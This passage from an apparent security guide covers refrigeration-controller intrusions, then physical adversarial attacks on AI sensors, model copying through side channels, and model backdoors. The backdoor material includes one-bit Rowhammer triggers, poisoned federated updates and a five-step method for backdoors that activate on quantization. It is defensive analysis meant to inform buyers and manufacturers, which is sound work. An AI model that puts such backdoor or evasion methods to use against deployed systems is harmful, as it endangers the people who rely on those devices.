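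**Management pages should be taken off the public internet**, which is the first item in the advice US agencies published on 5 November. Technicians who need remote access should connect through a VPN or gateway that the owner keeps up to date, from a short list of permitted addresses. Censys counted 2,991 exposed Danfoss panels on 11 October, 1,825 of them in France, according to Báo Mới (2026). TechCentral.ie reports that about 1,000 were still exposed worldwide in early November, after three weeks of news coverage. Disconnecting a compromised device does not make it trustworthy again. France's computer emergency team warned that even a factory reset will not secure it, according to Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*.

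**Each device should have its own credentials.** Changing the default password is not enough if the device has a hidden second login. *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*, by the industrial security company Claroty, describes a hidden maintenance login in a Danfoss controller that accepted a password calculated from the date. Anyone who worked out the calculation could log in as administrator, whatever password the owner had chosen. Copeland had a similar daily password in another product line. Jacobs's *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage* reports that the company's vice president of software told reporters customers had asked for repeatable passwords. Both companies have since released fixes. Buyers cannot find such a login by inspection, so purchase contracts should rule out any account that the buyer cannot see and disable.

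**Devices should accept only signed updates.** The manufacturer signs each file with a secret key, and the device installs nothing whose signature fails the check. The device should also refuse to reinstall old versions with known flaws. Secure boot, a start-up check that lets only signed software run, protects against an intruder who writes directly to the device's storage. Manufacturers should sign model files as well as firmware. A valid signature proves who sent a file, but the file may still have flaws.

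Refrigeration and office systems, such as payroll, have little or no reason to reach each other, so it makes sense to put them on separate networks. In Sweden, all 23 affected stores of the ICA chain had connected their refrigeration outside the centrally managed network. The ICA figures are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison in these attacks, although stores outside that network may also have had older equipment. In Belgium, the five affected Spar stores of the Colruyt group belonged to independent owners with their own systems. Separation works less well when a trusted supplier has a route in, as when the intruders reached the blood service through a supplier's remote monitoring software.

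Danfoss ended support for one of the compromised models, the AK-SC 355, in 2016 and for another, the AK-SM 800, in 2021. Both were still in use in shops in October 2026. Refrigeration equipment can last for decades, so a buyer should expect the electronics to lose support first and budget for replacing them. The contract should state when support ends and confirm that the device will work without a connection afterwards. For an AI-enabled device, it should also state how long the supplier will update the AI model, because security patches do not correct distribution shift.

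### Finding flaws quickly and patching slowly

The Danfoss flaws show how long a patch can take to reach a device. Danfoss published a fix for the hidden login in March 2025 and fixes for two related flaws in August 2025. Claroty waited until August 2026 to publish its research, to give customers time to install them. Yet the devices compromised in the French attack two months later included controllers of this supported model whose owners had never installed the updates.

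Owners may delay updates partly because of how manufacturers describe flaws. According to Diario TI, Danfoss's notice presented the first flaw as a way to obtain reports containing sensitive information. Claroty found that the flaw gave full administrative access. An owner who read only the notice could reasonably have put off the update, although CISA's *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series* scored the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity. Owners also delay because an update can stop equipment that has to run all day.

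Device owners often have no patch to install. Dragos, an industrial security company, found that 26% of the advisories on industrial flaws in 2025 came with no patch or workaround from the manufacturer, Báo Mới reports. On 20 November 2026 Danfoss disclosed another critical flaw, which could let a remote attacker run code without logging in. Danfoss was still preparing a fix at the time, and nobody has linked the flaw to the attacks.

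AI reduces the time attackers need. To find the hidden login, Claroty's researchers extracted the controller's firmware and traced a login request through several programs until they could reconstruct the password calculation. Coding assistants are good at this kind of code analysis, and the Romo case shows that they can help with a consumer product too. They also help attackers compare new firmware with old to see what the manufacturer fixed, which can reveal the flaw that remains in unpatched devices. Amir Preminger, Claroty's chief technology officer, says AI also lets attackers scan networks rapidly for weak access controls.

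Defenders can use the same tools, but finding a flaw does not protect a device until somebody updates it. A software company may repair a web service in an afternoon, but a chain with 500 shops has to test the firmware, find a quiet hour in each shop and send a technician wherever the update fails. Removing the public connection is usually quicker and also protects against undiscovered flaws, so owners should put it ahead of patching when they cannot do both at once. The British operation relied on disconnection while RDM prepared new firmware. Some markets legally require manufacturers to patch and report flaws, but the patch still has to be installed in each shop.

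### How much of the risk basic hygiene removes

Security specialists often claim that basic precautions would remove most of the risk of connected devices, and the refrigeration attacks strongly support this. The seven measures above, including the server-side check that the Romo lacked, would probably have prevented nearly all the damage in France. None of them is new, and they are inexpensive compared with the food a shop would lose.

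Extending the claim to AI-enabled devices is harder. The table applies the measures to some failures that such devices can have.

| Failure | Would the basic measures prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Intruder logs in to an exposed controller | Yes |
| Missing authorisation check on the manufacturer's server | Yes, but only the manufacturer can act |
| Intruder replaces the model file | Mostly, through signed updates and secure boot |
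| Supplier signs and sends a model with a backdoor | No, because the signature is genuine |
| Someone shows the camera an adversarial pattern | No, because the attacker never enters the network |
| A language model obeys text planted in a calendar entry | No, although narrow permissions limit the harm |
| The model meets snow after training on summer images | No, because there is no attacker |

There is a good case for doing basic security hygiene first, because the failures it leaves untouched are arguably mostly small. A person with a printed pattern has to stand in front of each camera, whereas a network intruder can reach 700 sites in a night. But some of the remaining failures can spread just as widely. A bad model update goes to every unit, planted text can reach every assistant that reads the same web page, and distribution shift can affect a whole fleet at once, for instance when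 the first snow falls across a country.

Past incidents don't show how large these remaining risks are. Most were attacks on devices without AI, because those are numerous and easy to break into. Attackers have little reason to design an adversarial pattern while default passwords still work, so such attacks are rare today but may not stay rare once owners fix the easier weaknesses.

The answer also depends on the device. The claim is probably right for an AI that adjusts a freezer within fixed limits, since the limits contain the model's mistakes and the main danger is an intruder who gets around them. It is probably wrong for a delivery robot on a public pavement, which could have a strong password, current firmware and no exposed ports and still fail to recognise a child in a Halloween costume.

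## Checking that sensor readings can be trusted

Passwords, signed updates and encrypted links protect data once a device has it. An attacker who sticks tape on a road sign or points a laser at a microphone changes the light or sound that reaches the sensor, before those protections apply. The sensor turns the false signal into numbers, and the device encrypts, signs and sends them like any others. The receiver can confirm which sensor sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but these checks don't detect that the reading was already wrong when the device sent it.

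### How a false reading gets in

An attacker can alter the scene in front of the sensor, for example with stickers on a sign, a printed pattern or a mirror. The camera still records a stickered sign accurately but the model misinterprets the image, so a better-trained model may get it right. (The section on assistants covers signs with text that a language model follows as an instruction.) Mirrors corrupt the measurement itself. Lidar calculates distance on the assumption that each laser pulse travels straight out and back. A mirror breaks that assumption, so a real object can vanish from the scan or a false one can appear. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an outdoor test on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving program, in which mirrors caused detection errors and then unsafe driving commands.

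An attacker can also trigger a sensor with energy its designers did not plan for. Microphones respond to light and ultrasound, and many cameras register infrared light that people cannot see. Many current sensors measure the magnetic field around a wire, so a nearby magnet adds false current to their readings, as in the ITU's example of a needless power cut. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which light misled the optical sensor that counts drops in a medical infusion pump. In these cases the measurement itself is false, and a better AI model cannot recover the true value.

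Electromagnetic compatibility certificates are weak evidence that a sensor can resist deliberate interference, because the tests cover only stray interference from other electronics. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that deliberate interference can enter a lidar's internal circuits even after strict compatibility testing. *ATLAS* (2026), a comparison of lidar attacks, reports that this method added 16,000 false points to a scan.

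A false reading may also come from another device, such as a hacked motion sensor that reports an empty room to a heating controller. Sen and Dasgupta list false data and replayed messages among the threats to edge sensors. A counter or timestamp inside each signed message stops replays, but a compromised sensor still holds a genuine key and can sign any reading the intruder chooses.

Accurate data can also do harm if it arrives late. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which delaying lidar data by one frame cut an object detector's accuracy score by 88.5%, because the detector relied on synchronised sensors. The receiver therefore has to check a message's age as well as its signature. It is sensible to let data from a neighbouring device make a device more cautious but never less. A roadside unit might slow a delivery robot down, but it should not make the robot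 ignore an obstacle in its own lidar scan. An intruder could still stop the robot, but that is usually better than a collision.

### Why a small change can mislead a model

The standard description of an adversarial input is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image as a list of numbers, y is its correct label and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker raises the loss by adding δ, a list of small changes, to the image, whereas training lowers it by changing the model's weights. The bound ε limits how much any one number can change, so that a person doesn't notice.

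Many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplied each of the 150,000 numbers in a small colour photograph by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and added up the results. Random noise of 0.03 per number would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.01. An attacker who made changes of the same size, but matched the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, would shift the total by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 4.5. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes roughly like this. A good score on noisy images is therefore poor evidence that a model will withstand an attacker.

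Someone who attacks a real sign cannot edit the camera's numbers. The attacker has to print one pattern that works from many distances and angles, in sun and in shade, so the problem changes:

maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x + m·δ)), y)

Each t is a random change of viewpoint, lighting or blur, and the attacker looks for a pattern that works well on average across all of them. The mask m confines the change to the area of the sticker. Attackers usually drop the tight bound ε because a camera would lose faint changes at a distance, so printed patterns tend to be conspicuous. The patterns must also use colours that a printer can reproduce. The attacker also needs a model to optimise against, and the pattern may not transfer if the product contains a different one.

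### Which attacks work outside the laboratory

Sugawara and colleagues tested seventeen popular voice-controlled products with their default settings. They varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command, and the microphone converted the light into the same signal that speech would have produced. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. The attack worked on every product at close range. Two smart speakers accepted commands at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor, from a beam no stronger than an ordinary laser pointer's. Earlier attacks with inaudible ultrasound had a range of less than 8 metres.

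The light also worked through closed windows. Because many of the products did not check who was speaking, the researchers could unlock a front door or open a garage through a linked account. The attacker needs careful aim and a line of sight to the microphone. The products date from 2019 or earlier, so the results do not show whether current smart speakers are vulnerable. Buyers can reasonably ask suppliers to test for this.

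#### Road signs

Attacks on road signs have transferred less well to products. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier report a specific wrong sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. A classifier only labels a picture, whereas a detector must also find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that such signs did not fool standard detectors at the time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial car's sign recognition, though only on one system.

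The broadest test on products, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), tried published attacks on commercial cars. Some worked every time against certain functions, but this success did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. The attacks came from work on academic models, so someone who tuned a pattern to one car might do better.

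One likely reason for the failures is that the cars store detected signs in memory. If a car keeps a sign in memory until it has driven past, an attacker who wants to hide the sign must fool the camera in every frame, because one correct reading is enough. If a sticker fools the camera in 84.8% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of fooling ten in a row is 0.848¹⁰, or about 19%, and the chance of fooling thirty in a row is below 1%. Real frames are not independent, so the true figures would be higher, but the per-frame success rate still overstates the risk that the car misses the sign. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that does not exist, because a single false reading persists.

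Several tests from 2026 used physical objects but ran on research models, so they do not show how a product would respond. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers put an infrared display in front of real signs at 5 to 20 metres. One classifier mostly misread the stop sign as "no vehicles" at every distance. The "physical world" experiments in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) had success rates of 66% to 73%, but used 1:18 scale model vehicles. Anyone who receives a test report should check what "physical" means in it.

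#### Lidar at driving speed

Before 2025, researchers had demonstrated lidar attacks on moving vehicles only at 5 km/h or less. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, also from NDSS 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested an attack on a car with a roof-mounted lidar on a private road. A person stood 2 metres from the lane. A roadside device tracked the approaching car from about 110 metres away and fired laser pulses that swamped the lidar's own. The team made four runs at each of six speeds.

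At 60 km/h, the attack hid the person in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at this speed, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detects the person there would probably not stop in time.

Some newer lidars mark their pulses so that they can recognise their own reflections. A modified attack on one of these, meant to hide a person, succeeded every time at 60 km/h until the car was 40 metres away, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The detector paired with this lidar missed the person about half the time at that range even without an attack, so the 50% is no evidence that the attack worked there. This is a good reason to ask for the error rate without an attack alongside every attack result.

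The team also attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving. The vehicle hit an inflatable model car at 5 km/h, and in another test at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The test site did not allow higher speeds with the software in control, so the team attacked the lidar on a fast car but tested the software's response only at low speed. Commercial robotaxis may also have defences that Autoware lacks.

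#### Drones that follow people

Some camera drones follow a person by keeping the box that their AI model draws around the person at a constant size. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed umbrellas with patterns that made the model draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. On a drone they had built, whose model they knew, their best umbrellas brought it within half a metre in every trial, but a person carried the drone by hand to imitate its flight.

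They then made ten flights with each of three commercial drones, and only one umbrella pattern worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. Two lighter drones that normally follow at about 2 metres crashed in six and eight flights out of ten. The attack succeeded less often on these products than in the laboratory, but too often to dismiss, and its success varied by model, so a supplier's general statement that such attacks "do not transfer" would not be enough.

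#### Why a component score predicts so little

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system. Tracking, planning and control can compensate for a bad frame, but they can also make a small error worse.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested 72 artificial disturbances, such as fog, glare and sensor noise, on recorded data, then injected those that ran fast enough into the live sensors of a full-size car on a public street at 20 km/h. No attacker was involved, but the comparison between recorded and live results applies to attacks as well. Randomly thinning the lidar points lost 26% of detections on the recordings, but the car still completed its route. Noise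 around individual vehicles lost only 6%, but the car collided at every strength tested. Vehicles briefly disappeared and reappeared between frames, which probably prevented the planner from settling on a path.

Two suppliers can therefore quote the same detection score for products that behave very differently on the road. An approver needs a result for the whole device, tested with the actuator moving, and should use the model's score only to choose what to test.

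### Using several sensors

Designers most often respond by adding sensors. In the practitioner survey *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 85% of participants named sensor fusion, the combination of data from several sensors, as a defence. A simple version is voting. Suppose a device accepts whatever at least two of its three sensors report, and an attack fools each sensor 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that the attack fools at least two is

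3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

If a single cause makes all three sensors wrong at once, the chance of a wrong vote stays at 10% and the extra sensors don't help. Most products fall between this case and fully independent errors. If half of each sensor's 10% error rate comes from a shared cause and the rest is independent, the vote is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

Two of three is also only one possible rule. The table uses the same 10% to compare rules for reporting an obstacle.

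| The device reports an obstacle when | Attack hides a real obstacle | Attack creates a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three detect it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three detect it | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any of these rules, but one cause fools all three | 10% | 10% |

A slow robot on a pavement can stop whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle, because a needless stop does little harm. On a motorway a needless stop is dangerous, so it may be better to stop only when two of three sensors detect an obstacle. Voting this way assumes that each sensor is usually right. If an attacker can fool each one independently 60% of the time, two-of-three voting raises the attacker's chance of success to 65%.

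Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together than identical ones, but an attacker may still be able to fool several at once. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a false object into the camera image and matching false points into the lidar data of 400 recorded driving scenes. The perception model accepted the object in 85.5% of cases. They simulated the signals and built no attack hardware, so the result shows how the model responds to perfectly coordinated signals, not how easily an attacker could produce them.

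Many products feed all their sensor data into one model instead of having the sensors vote, and that model may rely mostly on one sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites an attack that spoofed only the lidar and defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. A buyer can ask the supplier to feed in a false reading from one sensor at a time and show how the device responds. Each added sensor also costs money, uses power and memory, and gives attackers another way in. Sato and colleagues regard sensor fusion as far from sufficient on its own.

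### Checking readings against physics

A plausibility check compares a reading with what should be physically possible. Simple limits miss false values within the normal range, but the device can also check whether readings change as expected when it acts. If the freezer's separate limiter stops the compressor for ten minutes, the air should warm slightly, and a replayed recording of −18°C would not show this. The tolerance has to allow for cabinets that warm slowly and for sensor drift, which the section on reliability covers.

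A moving device can check its lidar against its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed that false lidar points could make a vehicle or robot miscalculate its position, even in cities and buildings full of landmarks. Their defence compares the movement the lidar implies with the movement the inertial sensors measure. It detected the attacks and limited the position error, using parts that most such machines already have. Sound can disturb some inertial sensors too, but an attacker would have to mislead both types of sensor at once and make their readings agree to defeat this check.

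Checks on a model's output are weaker when the attacker knows about them. Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard, which raises an alarm when a tracked box does not move like the object it supposedly contains. It caught 61% of their ordinary attacks but only 2.8% after they redesigned the patterns to evade it. Another check, VOGUES, caught 52% of the redesigned attacks but also raised an alarm for 66% of harmless umbrellas. Owners will probably turn off a check that often stops the drone by mistake. An approver should therefore ask for both the detection rate against attackers who know about the check and the false alarm rate in normal use.

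Detecting an attack does not restore the lost data. A lidar under the swamping attack returns a scan of nearly random points, which Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise easily. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that the scene cannot be rebuilt from these points, so a repair needs the raw signal from inside the sensor. A device without access to that signal has to slow down, stop or hand over to its fallback controller. Mirrors leave more usable data, and *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software that removes the false points they produce.

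### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data so that the model learns to classify them properly. Each training step must first run an attack against the current model, which multiplies the computation required. The manufacturer does that computation, but Sen and Dasgupta note that robust training methods often also produce larger and slower models, which is a bigger problem on a small chip. A microcontroller that barely holds its present model may have no room for a more robust one, and a slower model would be impractical on a camera that already takes 17 seconds to run detection.

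One way around this is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests it with two printed bars on a real speed limit sign. Four models classified photographs taken from four distances, all under 5 metres. They read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases without distillation and in 12 of 16 with it. This is a small sample, and the researchers had made the bars against other, fixed models, so an attacker who optimised against the distilled models might do better.

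Adversarial training also protects only against the attacks included in training. Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training for trackers like those in the drones, because most such methods address wrong labels. Adversarial training does not protect against commands sent to a microphone by laser, because the system recognises them as ordinary commands. In the practitioner survey, 30% of participants, mostly researchers, used adversarial training.

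Only 18.5% had added physical protection, such as shields, although it can be cheap. Sugawara and colleagues covered a microphone's chip with opaque resin and found that light on the chip no longer produced a signal, though light on the diaphragm, the membrane that vibrates with sound, still did. A speaker with several microphones can compare their signals to detect an attack, because a narrow beam reaches only one microphone while a voice reaches them all. The owner can also move the speaker out of sight of the window and require a PIN for the door lock. The PIN helps only if the lock refuses further attempts after a few wrong ones, and the researchers found products that let an attacker keep guessing.

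## Protecting the model stored on the device

An attacker who buys the product can open it at home and spend months trying to copy or alter the model inside, whereas someone attacking a sensor must get within range and often has only seconds. Other customers' units usually contain the same model, so locking up one camera does not protect the model. Hidden behaviour is a separate danger because it usually gets into the model before the device leaves the factory.

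### Copying

When an attacker copies a model, the manufacturer loses its investment and device owners are also at risk, because the attacker can design adversarial patterns in private and test them as often as necessary. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, describes a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones and small devices, back into a form that an attacker can analyse in full. Attacks that used this full access succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without it.

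#### Reading the file

The easiest way to copy a model is to read it from storage. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, a survey by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), cites a 2019 study that unpacked 16,500 Android apps and found 211 deep-learning models, of which developers had encrypted only 19.2%. A later study of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of models had no protection, depending on the store. These figures are several years old and describe phone apps, which anyone can download. For a camera or an appliance, the attacker must first extract the firmware, as Claroty's researchers did with the Danfoss controller.

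Encryption makes a model harder to copy, but the device must decrypt the model to run it. The survey describes apps that carried the decryption key in the same package as the model, and a tool that found a decrypted model in memory despite three layers of encryption. Nayan and colleagues conclude that encryption is very effective against bulk copying, since searching memory takes manual work on each app. That is less reassuring for a connected product, because extracting the model from one unit gives the attacker the model in every unit sold.

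#### Asking questions

An attacker who cannot read the model file can still train a copy on the model's answers. According to Nayan and colleagues, this can work even when the model returns labels without scores. Defenders can watch for unusual patterns of queries or add small errors to the answers. One such method reduced the model's own accuracy by 1% to 2% and the copy's accuracy by up to 65%.

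A cloud service can watch for unusual queries and block the account, but the owner of a device can disconnect it from the network and query it for weeks. Manufacturers can still slow an attacker by exposing only the outputs the product needs. A camera that outputs only "person" gives an attacker less information per query than one that also outputs a confidence score, such as 0.91.

#### Measuring emissions

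A chip draws slightly different amounts of current for different calculations, and the current produces a faint electromagnetic field that a probe can record. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, used this to attack Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, on a Coral development board. They removed the board's fan and heat sink, found the spot on the chip with the strongest signal and recorded the model running. They then identified the model's layers one at a time by running known layers on the same chip and looking for the one whose recording matched.

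The method identified the settings of each layer, such as its type and size, with an average accuracy of 99.91% across 18 models. It took about three hours per layer, so a 28-layer model would take three and a half days and the largest, with 242 layers, about a month. It recovers only the model's structure, not its weights, and the structure is already largely public if the product uses a well-known design such as MobileNet. The attacker must also be able to load models onto the board. A product that runs only signed models would reject them, but an attacker might get around this by making the comparison recordings on a development board with the same chip.

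Weights are harder to recover. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extracted them from NVIDIA Jetson devices, a family of small computers used in many robots. The attacker predicts the emissions that each possible value of a weight would cause and keeps the value that best fits the recordings. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that this took about 15 million recordings over ten days, and that the attacker had to know the model's structure and choose its inputs.

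Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* that these attacks generally assume that the attacker has an identical device to practise on and that the target has no countermeasures. Anyone can meet the first condition by buying two units. The paper's simulations also showed that recovering weights is inefficient because errors in one layer spread to others. Copying a model from the device's emissions is therefore realistic for a well-funded competitor, but most attackers would try reading the storage chip first.

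Emissions can also expose the data a device is processing. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues) presents an attack that recovers the inputs to a model on the Edge TPU. This is a privacy risk for any device that handles faces or medical images within reach of strangers.

### Altering

The simplest way to alter a model is to replace its file. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe researchers who added a hidden trigger to finished models in 54 of 116 Android apps without access to the training data. Another team left the models unchanged and altered the code that prepares each image, which worked on 81.56% of 320 apps. A signature on the model file would not have stopped the second team, so the signature check needs to cover everything between the sensor and the actuator, including the preprocessing code and the decision threshold.

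#### One flipped bit

An attacker can also change a weight after the device has checked the file and loaded it into memory. A quantized model typically stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number. The leftmost bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the weight 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the leftmost bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. Flipping the rightmost bit instead gives 4. If the input to this weight is 10, the weight's contribution to the total changes from 50 to −1,230 after the leftmost flip, or to 40 after the rightmost flip.

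A few well-chosen bits can therefore do far more damage than many random ones. In 2019 Rakin and colleagues reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits, whereas flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. They showed which bits to flip but flipped them in software, which is easier than doing so on real hardware. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) found that an attacker could reach far fewer of the required bits than earlier proposals had assumed.

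The usual hardware method is Rowhammer. Dynamic memory (DRAM), the main memory of computers and phones, stores each bit as a small electric charge in rows of tightly packed cells. A program that rapidly reads the same rows many thousands of times can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips, even without permission to write to those neighbouring rows.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a graphics card, flipping bits in its memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000, and a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. They ran their own program on the card, with its error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs isolated flips, switched off.

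Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, instead used a single bit flip to plant a backdoor, in an attack they call OneFlip. They picked a weight in the model's last layer that one flip would change from, say, 0.75 to 1.5, then computed a faint image pattern that raises the signal reaching that weight from 0.1 to 10. On an ordinary image, the altered weight contributes 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, too little to matter. With the pattern, it contributes 15, which outweighs the evidence for every other answer. The attack succeeded on average in 99.6% of images with the pattern, and accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.06%.

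| Result | Hardware | Weight format | Likeness to an IoT device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory | 16-bit | Very little |
| Li and colleagues | Two Intel desktop PCs | 32-bit | Little, because small devices mostly use 8-bit weights |

The 8-bit format alone does not protect a model, since *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-bit backdoor for quantized models. The type of memory matters more. Microcontrollers generally keep weights in flash storage and on-chip memory, which Rowhammer does not affect, but larger devices use DRAM, such as the low-power LPDDR4 on the Coral board. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which about 4,800 accesses were enough to flip a bit in LPDDR4, compared with 139,000 in the older DDR3.

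In principle, then, a camera or robot running Linux may be more susceptible to bit flips than an old PC, but the attacker must first get a program running on it. On a single-purpose camera, an intruder who has done that can often just replace the model file. Bit flips matter more on a vehicle computer or building gateway that runs software from several suppliers, because they can break the isolation between one supplier's program and another's model. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that manufacturing differences make each memory chip vulnerable in different places, so a bit-flip backdoor that works on one device may fail on the next.

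Error-correcting memory used to be enough to protect graphics cards because earlier attacks flipped so few bits. *GPUThor* (2026) presents an attack on cards that have it switched on. Li and colleagues note that most consumer hardware lacks it. A cheaper option for a connected device is to periodically reload the weights from verified storage or compare a checksum of the weights in memory with the correct value. Either takes time and energy, but a camera that is idle for most of the day can spare both.

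### Hiding

A backdoor can enter a model at any stage before the product ships. An attacker might add photographs of people wearing a certain patch to a public training set and label them as empty scenes. Li and colleagues argue that such attacks are less practical than they look, because manufacturers can inspect their data. But checking the 1.2 million images in the standard ImageNet training set would take 333 hours at one second per image, and a poisoned image may look like an ordinary labelling mistake.

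Many manufacturers download a trained model and adapt it to their task instead of training their own, so a single tampered file can end up in many products. The study of three app stores found one model in more than 80 apps, which users had downloaded millions of times. A manufacturer should record where each model came from and check the file against the publisher's signature. The section on suppliers covers tampering by the publisher itself.

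#### Poisoned federated learning

In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a server, which averages them to update the shared model. The owner's data stays on the device, but the server must accept changes from devices it does not control.

Suppose 99 thermostats each send a server an update that would raise a model weight by 0.01, and one hacked thermostat sends an update that would lower it by 5. If the server averages the updates, the weight changes by (0.99 − 5) / 100, or about −0.04, so one device has reversed the direction of the change. If the server uses the median instead, the weight rises by 0.01. The server can also cap the size of each update.

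These defences may reject legitimate suggestions because they are unusual. Sen and Dasgupta note that a server cannot see the local data, which makes it hard to tell manipulation from real differences between devices. A median might discard what a few thermostats in the mountains have learned about snow. The defences also conflict with privacy. Some systems encrypt the suggestions so that the server sees only their sum, since individual suggestions can reveal the data behind them. The server then cannot take a median or single out a suspicious device. Buyers should ask which of the two protections a product has, and whether they can turn off their device's participation.

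#### Backdoors that wait for quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 0.01, every weight between 0.045 and 0.055 becomes 0.05. Many different full-size models therefore produce the same compressed model, and an attacker can exploit this.

1. The attacker trains a model with a backdoor and quantizes it with a tool that manufacturers commonly use.
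2. For each weight, the attacker notes the range of values that would round to the same stored number.
3. The attacker continues training the full-size model until the trigger no longer has any effect, but keeps every weight inside its range.
4. The attacker publishes this full-size model, which behaves normally.
5. The manufacturer quantizes it to fit a small chip. Every weight rounds back to the number from the first step, and the backdoor returns.

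Rounding alone can change a model's answer. Suppose the trigger sets 1,000 inputs of a detector to 1, and the detector reports an empty scene if their weighted total exceeds 48. In the published model each of these weights is 0.046, so the total is 46 and the camera still reports the person. Quantization rounds each weight to 0.05, which raises the total to 50, and the camera reports an empty scene. As with adversarial changes to an image, the small errors add up because the attacker has made them all push the total in the same direction.

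Hong and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on image classifiers in 2021. The backdoor is not active in the full-size model, so even a tester who tried the exact trigger there would see a correct answer. The attacker has to predict the step size, but this is often easy because many tools calculate it from the largest weight in each layer. If the manufacturer first adapts the model to its own data, many weights will move out of their ranges. This may break the backdoor, but not always.

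The manufacturer therefore has to test the file that ships, which it must do anyway to measure the accuracy lost to compression. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. A more useful test is to run the full-size and compressed models on the same varied inputs and investigate every case where their answers differ sharply. Some tools, which should be run on the compressed file, search for the smallest pattern that pushes a model towards each possible answer and flag any answer that needs a suspiciously small one. These tools do not protect against a bit that somebody flips after the product ships, and Li and colleagues report that their one-bit backdoor resists common defences.

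### What the defences cost on a small chip

A survey of microcontrollers cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues concluded that masking, which randomises calculations so that emissions reveal less, demands too much computation for such chips. Secure boot and settings that lock the chip's memory against reading or writing remain practical. The table compares these with the other main options.

| Measure | Cost on a small chip | Protects against | Does not protect against |
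|---|---|---|---|
| Locked memory and debugging port | Almost none, but repairs become harder | Easy copying of the file | Emission measurements, queries |
| Secure boot that also checks the model | A key in the chip and a slower start | Replaced firmware or model files | Changes in memory after the start, signed models with a backdoor |
| Trusted execution environment | Slower inference, and many chips lack one | Reading the model from memory | Queries, some emission measurements |
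| Remote attestation | A key in the chip, some radio traffic and a server to check the answers | Altered software that would otherwise go unnoticed | Copying, approved models with a backdoor |
| Testing the compressed model | None on the chip, but laboratory time for the manufacturer | Some backdoors, including those that quantization activates | Copying, later tampering |

Secure boot offers the best value, but products may apply it incompletely. If the start-up check covers only the firmware, the device will accept any model. The check also runs only when the device starts, so a camera that restarts once a year will verify its model only that often unless the manufacturer schedules further checks.

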